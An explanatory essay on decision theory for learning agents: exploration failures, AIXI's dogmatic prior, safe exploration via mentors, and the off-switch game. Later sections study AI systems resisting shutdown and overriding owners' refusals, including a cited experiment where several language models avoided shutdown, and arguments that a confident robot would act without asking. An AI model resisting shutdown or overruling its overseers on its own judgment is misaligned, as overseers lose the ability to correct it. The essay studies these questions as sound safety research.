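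They also introduce a second oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which answers questions about the agent's own averaged forecast. A reflective oracle assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that run forever without printing anything, while the new oracle leaves those programs out, as Solomonoff's method does. However, the new oracle requires all the agents to share one prior, and each agent can consult it only a limited number of times per action, so they can plan only a finite number of steps ahead.

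### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, a hypothesis can state a few regularities and leave the rest of the world unspecified. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced the theory as a modification of Bayesian decision theory for situations where the true environment may lie outside anything the agent can consider, or where the environment may be able to simulate what the agent will do.

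In its simplest form, a hypothesis h assigns to each action x a *credal set*, h(x), which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions over outcomes. The agent values an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, and a hypothesis by its best action:

v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of the expected reward of x under P

V_h = max over x of v_h(x)

Suppose Alice plays matching pennies against Bob, whom she can't model. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and she can play heads, play tails or toss a fair coin. She considers two hypotheses about Bob. The table shows the lowest expected reward that each hypothesis allows.

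| Alice's action | Bob may do anything | Bob's chance of heads is at least 70% in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Play heads | 0 | 0.7 |
| Play tails | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the first hypothesis, Alice's best action is to toss the coin, which wins half the time whatever Bob does. This hypothesis is true even if Bob is far more complex than Alice and can predict everything about her except how the coin lands. So she has a true hypothesis without needing to describe his strategy.

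To find out whether she can do better, she could play heads for 200 rounds, then keep playing heads as long as she has won at least 60% of all rounds so far. If her share drops below that, she tosses the coin from then on. If the second hypothesis is true, she will almost certainly keep playing heads and win about 70% of the time or more. If it is false, the worst Bob can do is win all 200 trial rounds, which leaves her with about 100 fewer wins than she would expect from tossing the coin. Over 10,000 rounds she still wins about 49%. Bob gains nothing by letting her win at first, because she stops playing heads while her overall share is still close to 60%.

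The guarantee that the theory seeks concerns *regret*. If V* is the value of the true hypothesis and there are T rounds, then

regret = T × V* − expected total reward

The goal is a learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whichever hypothesis is true, so that its average regret per round approaches zero. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies problems in which the agent faces the same choice in every round. For a large class of these problems, regret grows in proportion to √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the average regret per round.

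Learning theorists usually take another approach to missing hypotheses. They seek a learner that does nearly as well as the best strategy on a given list, whatever the environment. Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning, where actions can affect later rounds, such a learner usually needs an impractical amount of data.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that the full theory goes beyond credal sets by pairing each probability component with an offset, a number added to the expected reward. The offset records the reward at stake in outcomes that the evidence has ruled out. Without it, an agent that plans for the worst case could update on new evidence and abandon a plan it had correctly judged best beforehand.

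### Objections to planning for the worst

Critics of infra-Bayesianism argue that its guarantees are weak. Regret compares Alice's results only with the worst-case result guaranteed under the true hypothesis. If Bob repeats each move many times before switching, she could win nearly every round by expecting him to repeat his last move, but winning half the rounds already satisfies the guarantee under "Bob may do anything". To do better, she needs a hypothesis that Bob plays in long runs. Lacking a hypothesis can therefore still make her do worse, although here she misses possible wins without becoming confident of something false.

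The guarantee also does little to constrain how an agent behaves when things go unexpectedly well. Suppose "Bob may do anything" is Alice's only hypothesis and Bob lets her win the first 1,000 rounds. She could then deliberately lose the next 1,000 and still have zero regret, because she would have won half of the 2,000 rounds. Adding her second hypothesis would rule out this policy, because under that hypothesis she can win 70% of rounds. In general, an agent needs enough hypotheses to account for most of the good things that happen to it. Nobody has yet shown which set of hypotheses would be rich enough for the real world and still small enough to use.

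Computing power is another obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak found a learner that runs in polynomial time and has regret of about √T when the rewards and the constraints in each hypothesis are linear and the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball. They also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so efficient learners for those exist only if P = NP.

These results on regret also assume that the reasoner can recover from its mistakes. Alice can experiment for 200 rounds because she always has the same three choices in the next round. If one of her actions could end the game, she might have no safe way to find out which hypothesis was true.

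## Why an optimal agent can stop learning too early

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, unlike a forecaster, who sees the next observation whatever she predicts. If a false belief makes an action look unattractive, the agent will avoid that action and never collect the evidence that would correct the belief. This can happen even if the agent updates and plans perfectly and its hypotheses include the truth.

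### Giving up on a good machine

*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies this problem for a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and has to choose from a finite list of prices. Each price she tries brings in money and information. Rothschild showed that a seller who balances the two optimally may never learn the true demand. The title refers to the standard version of the problem, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".

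Suppose the first machine pays 0.5 in every round. The second pays 1 or nothing, and its chance of paying is either 0.8 or 0.3, with equal prior probability. The gambler's discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one round later is worth 0.9 times as much to her. Playing the first machine forever is then worth 0.5/(1−0.9), or 5, and playing the second forever is worth 8 if its chance of paying is 0.8.

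In the first round, the second machine pays 0.55 on average, so she tries it. Each failure multiplies the odds that it is good by 0.2/0.7, and after three failures in a row the probability, p, is 8/351, or 2.3%. To find out whether a fourth try could be worthwhile, imagine that someone will tell her immediately afterwards, for free, whether the machine is good. She can't do better than that in reality, so a fourth try is worth at most

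0.3 + 0.5p + 0.9 × [8p + 5(1−p)] = 4.8 + 3.2p

The first two terms are the average payment from the try, and the rest is the value of playing on with full knowledge. The total exceeds 5 only if p is above 1/16. At 2.3% it is 4.87, so she should go back to the safe machine and stay there forever. She learns nothing about the other machine by playing the safe one, so her probability stays at 2.3% and the calculation gives the same result in every later round.

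A good machine fails three times in a row with probability 0.2³, so she abandons at least 0.8% of good machines. The true figure is higher because the bound assumed she gets free information. Under the exact optimal strategy, she quits if the first two rounds both fail, which happens with 4% of good machines. Including later losing streaks, the total is about 8%, and on those machines she gives up 0.8 per round for 0.5 from then on.

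More patience reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With a discount factor of 0.99, four failures at the start are still enough to make her quit. If she could watch someone else play the second machine, her posterior would converge to the truth. But she has to play it herself to get that evidence, and given her prior, she expects to lose more reward by playing than she would gain from what she learns.

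### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter proved a much stronger result about AIXI with the help of the punishing environment described earlier. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the value of a policy be its expected discounted average reward. Choose any computable policy, π, however foolish, and any small number ε. Then there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows π for as long as it expects π to earn more than ε. The proof goes roughly as follows:

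1. Take the averaged forecasts of an ordinary universal prior. Build a second environment, "hell", that matches these forecasts exactly while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.
2. Make a new prior in which hell and the ordinary forecasts have weights in the ratio 1 to ε. Every environment that had positive weight still has it, so the new prior is also universal.
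3. Because the two match while the agent follows π, the odds stay at 1 to ε.
4. Following π has the same value under both, and by assumption this is more than ε. Deviating earns nothing in hell and at most 1 otherwise, so its value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π, and the argument applies again at the next step.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell, and no amount of experience will change that belief. Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, this prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half.

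The LessWrong post *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* describes a hypothetical AIXI that prints "I am stupid" forever for this reason. Its owners could try to stop it by withholding reward. Once it expected less than ε reward from continuing to print, it would risk hell for the small chance of something better. But if ε is tiny, an occasional accidental reward might be enough to keep it printing.

Such a prior would do a forecaster little harm, because switching to it with ε = 0.01 adds at most 7 bits to her total log loss, however long the sequence. But the same switch can determine every action an agent ever takes. The invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of universal machine matters for prediction, therefore has no counterpart for AIXI.

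Nobody would choose this prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind it as unnatural, although nobody has defined a natural one. The threat of hell also works only on agents that care about the future. It doesn't affect an agent that values only its next reward, and AIXI with such a short horizon succeeds at predicting sequences.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Other agents may do better in a particular environment. This is Bayes-optimality for actions instead of estimates. The Legg–Hutter score, a proposed measure of machine intelligence, uses the same average, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

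The dogmatic prior shows how much an agent's score depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum when another machine defines the score. Any computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some machine.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter's exposition of AIXI, also proves that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This doesn't depend on the prior, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has the same property. If policy B did better than policy A in some environment and never did worse, there would be a point where the two first choose differently. Some computable environment leads up to that point and then gives a reward of 1 forever for A's choice and 0 forever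 for any other. B does worse there, which contradicts the assumption that it never does.

*Asymptotic optimality* is a more demanding standard. It requires that, in every computable environment, an agent's expected future reward approach the best achievable from its current position. According to Meulemans and colleagues, researchers had conjectured that AIXI would meet a strong version of this standard, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it doesn't. Because a Bayesian agent with a fixed prior eventually stops exploring, it fails to meet even a weaker version, which requires only that its average shortfall over time approach zero. *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013) traces the new difficulties to the agent being active, whereas a sequence predictor only observes.

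*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example of an agent that stops exploring. One lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step, when it switches to 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening and spreads the rest over all possible steps, with less on later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second lever once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875.

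If the agent tries the lever at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the lever will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the lever again and will not find out if it starts giving rewards at step 200.

The theorem that a Bayesian's forecasts converge to the truth still holds in all these cases, but it covers only what the agent observes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that the agent learns the true value of its own policy, but not the value of actions it doesn't take. For example, AIXI under the dogmatic prior learns exactly how much reward it gets by following π and is wrong about what would happen if it did something else.

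Leike and Hutter note an important exception. A Bayes-optimal agent does become asymptotically optimal if it looks further and further ahead and its environment has a simple state structure in which it can always get from any state to any other.

### Actions that confirm a wrong model

An agent whose hypotheses leave out the truth can keep making the same mistake even if it never stops experimenting. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such an agent can settle. By Berk's theorem, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. But an agent's actions affect its data, so they also affect which hypothesis is nearest. A strategy is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

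- the strategy is optimal given the belief;
- the belief gives probability only to the hypotheses nearest to the truth, where the divergence is averaged over the data that the strategy itself produces.

In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the belief must be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if Bayesian learners with wrong models settle into stable behaviour, that behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

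One of their examples is a worker who faces rising tax rates but thinks that tax takes the same share of every dollar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she pays z²/400 thousand dollars in tax when she earns z thousand, and that the effort is as bad for her as losing z²/200 thousand. At an income of $80,000, she pays $16,000, or 20%, so she believes she keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar. The effort of earning the last dollar is also as bad for her as losing 80 cents, so she thinks she is working exactly the right amount. She therefore earns $80,000 again, and her next tax bill is 20%, as she expected.

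In fact, she keeps only 60 cents of the last dollar and would be better off earning about 67 thousand. If she happened to earn that much one year, her bill would show a rate of only 17%. She would conclude that extra work pays even better than she had thought, work more the next year, and soon be earning about 80 thousand again.

A different false model would not harm her. Suppose she believed that everyone pays a fixed amount plus a constant rate on each dollar. In Esponda and Pouzo's model, income also varies a little by chance, and from these variations she would learn the correct tax rate on an extra dollar at her income. She would still be wrong about the tax system as a whole, but she would work the right amount.

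Behaviour need not settle on a single action. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the low price earns far more. Her hypotheses all understate how strongly buyers react to price. When she charges 2, the best-fitting hypothesis predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, so she wants to raise the price. When she charges 10, the evidence favours hypotheses under which the low price is better. In the only equilibrium, she mixes the two prices, charging 2 in 35 cases out of 36.

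### Exploring more

The obvious fix for both the gambler and AIXI is to explore more than is Bayes-optimal. Thompson sampling does this by drawing a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting as if it were true. After three failures, the gambler would still play the second machine about one time in 44. She would play it less often after each further failure, but if the machine is good, she will eventually find out.

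Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that for any countable set of environments that contains the true one, the expected gap between a Thompson sampling agent's future reward and the best achievable reward shrinks to zero. This happens even with a bad prior, though it can take longer.

The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one machine always pays slightly less than 1, one of n others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If the first machine pays 0.999 and there are 1,000 others, a Bayes-optimal agent chooses the first machine every time. Over 1,000 rounds, it earns about 1 less than someone who knows the best machine. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines before it finds the best one, so it earns about 500 less.

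The gambler can recover from her bad choices, but an agent in an environment with *traps*, situations it can enter but never leave, can lose all future reward through one bad choice. Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps, because it compares the agent's reward only with the best available from its current position. In a trap where every action earns nothing, any action is optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, since they might contain "hidden treasure".

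### Why trying everything is fatal

Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this worry. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will, with probability one, eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer reach any dangerous state must have lost most of its power to act.

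The proof first shows that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must try every sequence of actions over and over. Suppose the agent has endless opportunities to jump off a roof but does so only five times. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after a sixth jump. An agent that never jumps a sixth time would fall short of the optimum in that environment. So it must jump again, and the same argument applies after every later jump.

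If each jump has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most about 37% after 100 jumps and 0.004% after 1,000. If it keeps jumping forever, its chance of survival is zero. It can avoid destruction only if the opportunity to jump disappears.

The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever. Without that assumption, an agent might be justified in no longer exploring, but Cohen and colleagues note that the known asymptotically optimal agents would still be destroyed or incapacitated. These include Thompson sampling and Inq, an agent from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) that explores more often when it expects to learn more.

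The result makes Orseau's less troubling. If AIXI stops exploring because the risk is no longer worth taking, that seems reasonable, as Cohen and colleagues say. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and sensibly never tested it. But this defense applies only to an agent whose prior gives a good estimate of the risks. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI is just as cautious about things that are safe.

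The theorem doesn't establish when the agent will be destroyed, and it applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. For example, an agent that already knew that jumping off a roof brings no hidden reward wouldn't have to try it.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent should leave exploration to a mentor, such as a person who knows the surroundings. Their agent, Mentee, normally takes the action with the highest expected reward. At each step it may instead let the mentor choose, with a higher probability when it would learn more from watching. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so it defers to the mentor less and less often. In the long run, it earns at least as much reward as the mentor.

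They tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid containing walls, reward dispensers and traps in which an agent loses 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, Inq, a third exploring agent and the mentor itself, and it let the mentor choose only about 7% of its moves. The three exploring agents kept exploring until they fell into a trap.

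Mentee explores safely, but when it acts on its own it trusts its posterior, and it can still fall into a trap if it generalises badly. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is cautious at those moments too. The agent lists its hypotheses about the world from most to least probable until they cover more than a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%, and chooses the policy whose worst outcome under any of them is best. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst outcome.

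With equal prior probabilities, a gambler who followed this rule wouldn't play the second machine herself, because its worst case is 0.3. If the mentor played it and won four times in a row, the probability that the machine is good would rise to 98%. She would then drop the bad hypothesis from her list and start playing.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent also eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and asks the mentor less and less often. With enough pessimism, it will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before, provided the event is within a complexity limit that the designers set in advance. This includes events the designers never thought of.

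The agent also avoids new things that would have been good, unless the mentor tries them first. The mentor could itself cause a disaster, so the designers need one they can trust. The proof also assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. A set of hypotheses large enough to make that plausible would generally make the posterior intractable to compute.

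## The claim that a rational assistant would accept being switched off

Agents that consult a mentor do so because their designers gave them a rule for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues have argued that an assistant might defer to people without any such rule. If it is uncertain what people want and treats their commands as evidence, maximising expected utility should lead it to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved a theorem to this effect in *The Off-Switch Game*.

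### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the game, the robot is instead considering an action whose value to its owner, U, it doesn't know. Shutdown has a value of zero. The robot has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth U;
- propose the action and wait, after which the owner either allows it (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0);
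- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The argument that it should wait has four premises:

1. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for its owner by her own standards.
2. It gives positive probability to U being above zero and to U being below zero.
3. The owner knows whether U is positive, and she switches the robot off exactly when U is negative.
4. The robot knows this, so it treats a shutdown command as evidence that the action would have been harmful.

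By waiting, the robot gets the benefit whenever the action is good and avoids the harm whenever it is bad. Its advantage over the better of the other two options is

min { E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

which is positive under the second premise, even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) retells an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. A robot could book its owner an expensive hotel, and its prior over the benefit to her is uniform from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected benefit of 10. If the robot asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the average benefit is 30. Otherwise the benefit is zero. Asking therefore has an expected benefit of 18.

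The argument depends heavily on the second premise. If the robot's prior is uniform from 0 to 60, booking and asking are both worth 30, so the robot gains nothing by deferring. The owner may hate the hotel, but the robot's prior rules that out. If the robot thinks she might make mistakes, it will treat any refusal as one.

The link between the owner's commands and the action's value, U, matters just as much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the owner with lightning, which might also switch the robot off but doesn't depend on U. Waiting for such a random event never beats the better of the robot's other two options, acting at once or switching itself off.

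The theorem applies only to a system that already has the goal in the first premise. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes giving an AI system that goal as a difficult open problem. Experiments on language models don't settle whether they have it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through maths problems and learned partway that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. This result is consistent with an assistant that was unsure what its users wanted, but also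 with one that follows the clearest instruction.

### When the owner makes mistakes

Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, however much is at stake. In the hotel example, she then approves a good hotel with probability 1−e and a bad one with probability e. Good hotels contribute 0.6 × 30 = 18 to the average and bad ones 0.4 × (−20) = −8, so asking is worth

18(1−e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

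Booking without asking is still worth 10, so the robot stops asking once e exceeds 8/26, or about 31%.

For a uniform prior from −a to b, with b larger than a, the robot asks only if the error rate e satisfies e/(1−e) < (a/b)². The error rate it tolerates therefore falls quickly as it becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Possible benefit | Act without asking | Ask an owner who never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts |
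|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

Neth uses the case in the second row to argue that the theorem doesn't guarantee deference. People mishear, lie about their preferences and deceive themselves, so an error rate above 1.2% is easy to believe. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will act without asking.

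These figures assume that the owner errs as often about important matters as about trivial ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which she errs less often when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. With β = 5, she refuses 27% of the time when a hotel is worth 5 to her, but less than 2% of the time when it is worth 20. With a prior from −10 to 90, she errs in about 6% of all cases, yet asking is worth slightly more than acting, 40.2 against 40. Whether asking is better can therefore depend more on which mistakes people make than on how often they make them.

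If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × S − |μ| × P(override)

S is the average rate at which the owner becomes more likely to permit the action as U rises, and an override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and its owner is responsive, and less when it is confident in the action. Their example of when the robot shouldn't wait is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler's use of an off switch would reveal very little about whether the car was doing it.

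Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants would strengthen its incentive to wait. But in simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the step in which the robot learns its owner's preferences. The owner first sends the robot a list of her choices, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot infers her utility from these and then decides whether to act, ask or do nothing. If she sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty, asking is never optimal. If answering a question is any burden to her, a robot with no uncertainty won't ask even an owner who never errs.

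Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never asked. Three robots that kept an approximate posterior did ask, and made similar decisions even though their approximations differed in quality. This is good evidence that a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none. But the human and the robot in these simulations shared the correct prior, and Benavoli and colleagues leave open what happens when they don't.

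### Learning from a command without obeying it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information, which shows that looking at free evidence before deciding never lowers expected utility. Neth points out that the theorem doesn't cover the off-switch game, because a robot that defers gives up the option of hearing a refusal and acting anyway.

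In his example with a prior from −10 to 90, suppose the owner errs 2% of the time. After a refusal, the robot puts the chance that she really dislikes the hotel at 84%. But the worst hotels are worth −10 to her and the best are worth 90, so the expected benefit of booking is still about 2.8, and the robot would overrule her. Good's theorem still holds, because listening and then choosing is worth 40, the same as not listening. Obeying her answer is worth 39.7.

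Good's theorem also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth notes that an agent with extra concern for bad outcomes may refuse free evidence because the evidence might mislead it. An agent that uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones may also refuse free evidence. Designers may have good reasons to build either kind of agent.

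A real machine would also find it hard to justify certainty about its own updating, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable and hardware can fail. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 2% chance that it will mishandle the owner's answer and do the opposite of what she wants. The calculation is the same as for an owner who errs 2% of the time, so the robot again does better by not asking. A robot that correctly recognises its own fallibility can therefore have less reason to defer.

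Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior may be right to ignore some commands. But designers adopted this approach because they couldn't write down the correct reward function, and writing down the correct prior over human preferences may be just as hard. In his high-stakes example, also from Russell, a robot considers a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky orange forever. If the robot is confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about people's answers, it goes ahead without asking.

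### Preferences that the robot cannot represent

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that learns from the many orders it receives. In each round of their simulations, the robot could take one of 10 actions, each described by 10 numerical features. The human's reward was a weighted sum of the features, and only she knew the weights. She was noisily rational, meaning that she was more likely to order better actions but sometimes ordered worse ones. The robot saw her order and then chose an action, which could differ from the one she ordered.

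If its model is correct, a Bayes-optimal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better whenever the human is fallible. In the long run, it follows the human's orders only when they are the best ones. Milli and colleagues conclude that complete obedience has a drawback, because an obedient robot can never do better than the person giving the orders.

The results change when the robot's list of features is wrong. A robot whose list includes irrelevant features obeys more than it should at first, but it eventually learns to ignore those features. A robot whose list is missing features obeys less than it should, and may do worse than if it had simply obeyed. By Berk's theorem, such a robot can become certain of whichever wrong set of preferences fits the orders best.

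Missing features lead to disobedience. Suppose, for example, that a robot describes hotels only by comfort and location. Hotel A scores 1 on both, hotel B scores 0 and hotel C scores −1. No weights make B the best of the three. If the owner chooses B because it is quiet, the robot has to treat her order as a mistake and will never follow it. In this respect, a longer list of features is much safer than a shorter one.

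Milli and colleagues also compared the Bayes-optimal robot with one that ignores its prior and uses the weights that make the orders so far most probable. This maximum-likelihood robot takes the same actions even if it is wrong about how often the human errs. The probability of the orders depends only on the ratio of the weights to the noise, so a wrong noise level multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The Bayes-optimal robot is more fragile when its model of the human is wrong, because it balances the orders against its prior. If it thinks the human errs more often than she does, it relies too much on the prior.

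The simpler robot can also sometimes detect that features are missing. It follows nearly any first order, because some set of weights almost always makes that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey ten orders while checking whether it would have followed each one if that order had come first. If it would often have refused, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it switches to obeying every order. This test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

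### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers programming errors that learning doesn't correct. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, while the robot gives each value a probability of one half. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, in which case the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

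The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human tells it and whatever it believes about θ. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These cases lower her average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2 to her, so her average is negative whatever orders she gives.

Carey then adds a shutdown command that the robot can follow after it has chosen the risky action. This changes nothing, because the faulty robot values shutdown at 0 and continuing at 2 or more. If the designers instead make the robot obey the shutdown command automatically, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. The human then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

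However, the faulty robot may find a way to avoid the situation in which the command works. Carey tries two repairs:

- A large reward for shutdown makes the faulty robot comply, but a working robot then shuts down too, so the human gets nothing from either.
- A reward equal to whatever the robot would otherwise have earned leaves it indifferent once it can receive the command. If avoiding that situation costs the robot a little, it stays and can be shut down. If avoiding it brings even a tiny gain, perhaps because the switch contains useful parts, the robot avoids it, and the human's average is negative again.

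The test that Milli and colleagues proposed wouldn't catch every such error either. Suppose the robot's software treats two actions as one, and the robot always performs the worse version. When the human orders the better version, the robot records a correct prediction, so it passes the test and keeps performing the worse version indefinitely.

These cases are consistent with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the robot has the right objective and the right prior. But people want a shutdown button mainly for when something has gone wrong. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, and the examples show that this is hard to arrange.

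### Learning what people want, then refusing to stop

Another objection is that even if the robot is uncertain and people know better, it could learn what they know without letting them switch it off. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives an example in which an AI system has three hypotheses about the correct utility function. When it starts to act on one of them, its programmers try to switch it off. It infers that this hypothesis was wrong and gives the other two a probability of one half each.

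Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system can achieve 100 if it pursues the right goal and nothing if it pursues the wrong one. Guessing, or dividing its effort equally, is then worth 50. If people would achieve 60 after switching it off, accepting shutdown is better than guessing. But the system could also resist, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal. If the delay reduces the result by 5, resisting is worth 95, which is better than accepting shutdown.

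Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted this limitation themselves. In their game, the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it may have a reason to disable the switch, gather information from them and then decide.

If designers made the system believe that it can't learn any more by watching people, they would also remove its reason to defer, as Arbital explains. The system accepts shutdown because it expects people's choices to score well on the correct utility function. If they do, those choices depend on which function is correct, so the system can learn from them.

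Some defenders of utility uncertainty reply that resisting would be the right choice in this example. If the true preferences are among the three hypotheses and the system's other beliefs are accurate, resisting would get people 95 instead of 60 by their own standards. It is bad for them only if the system is mistaken, for instance because its prior gave their real preferences zero probability. On this view, the problem is a misspecified prior, which would cause trouble for any method of learning values.

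That diagnosis seems correct, but it supports most of the critics' case. The critics hoped that willingness to accept shutdown would protect people if the designers got the prior or the learning procedure wrong. If the system defers only until it has learned all it can, the designers still need a procedure that gives the right answer with unlimited evidence, which many researchers regard as the hardest part. Uncertainty might still be useful in the meantime, because full updating could be a long way off and research on human preferences might progress fast enough to keep the systems' models acceptable.

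### Whether a broad prior is enough

Russell defended the approach in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). In the article's example, an AI system is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. Russell objected that this could happen only if the system's prior ruled out everything else people might want. His system would start with a weak, broad prior and narrow it gradually, asking permission and choosing cautious actions as it did so. People might object even to continued observation, so the system would ask about that too unless observing was certain to be harmless.

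Yudkowsky answers that the system will stop investigating once it expects that gathering more evidence won't be worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to protect itself from shutdown now. He also thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the system could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing can correct.

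A broad prior removes the most obvious failure, since a robot that gives harm some probability can learn from a refusal. But that probability also has to be large enough to make the robot wait for its owner's decision. Suppose a plan is worth 30 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is catastrophic. The robot gives catastrophe a probability of 1/10,000, and its owner errs 1% of the time. By waiting for her decision, the robot avoids an expected loss of about 0.1 from catastrophe but loses an expected 0.3 through mistaken refusals, so it acts without asking.

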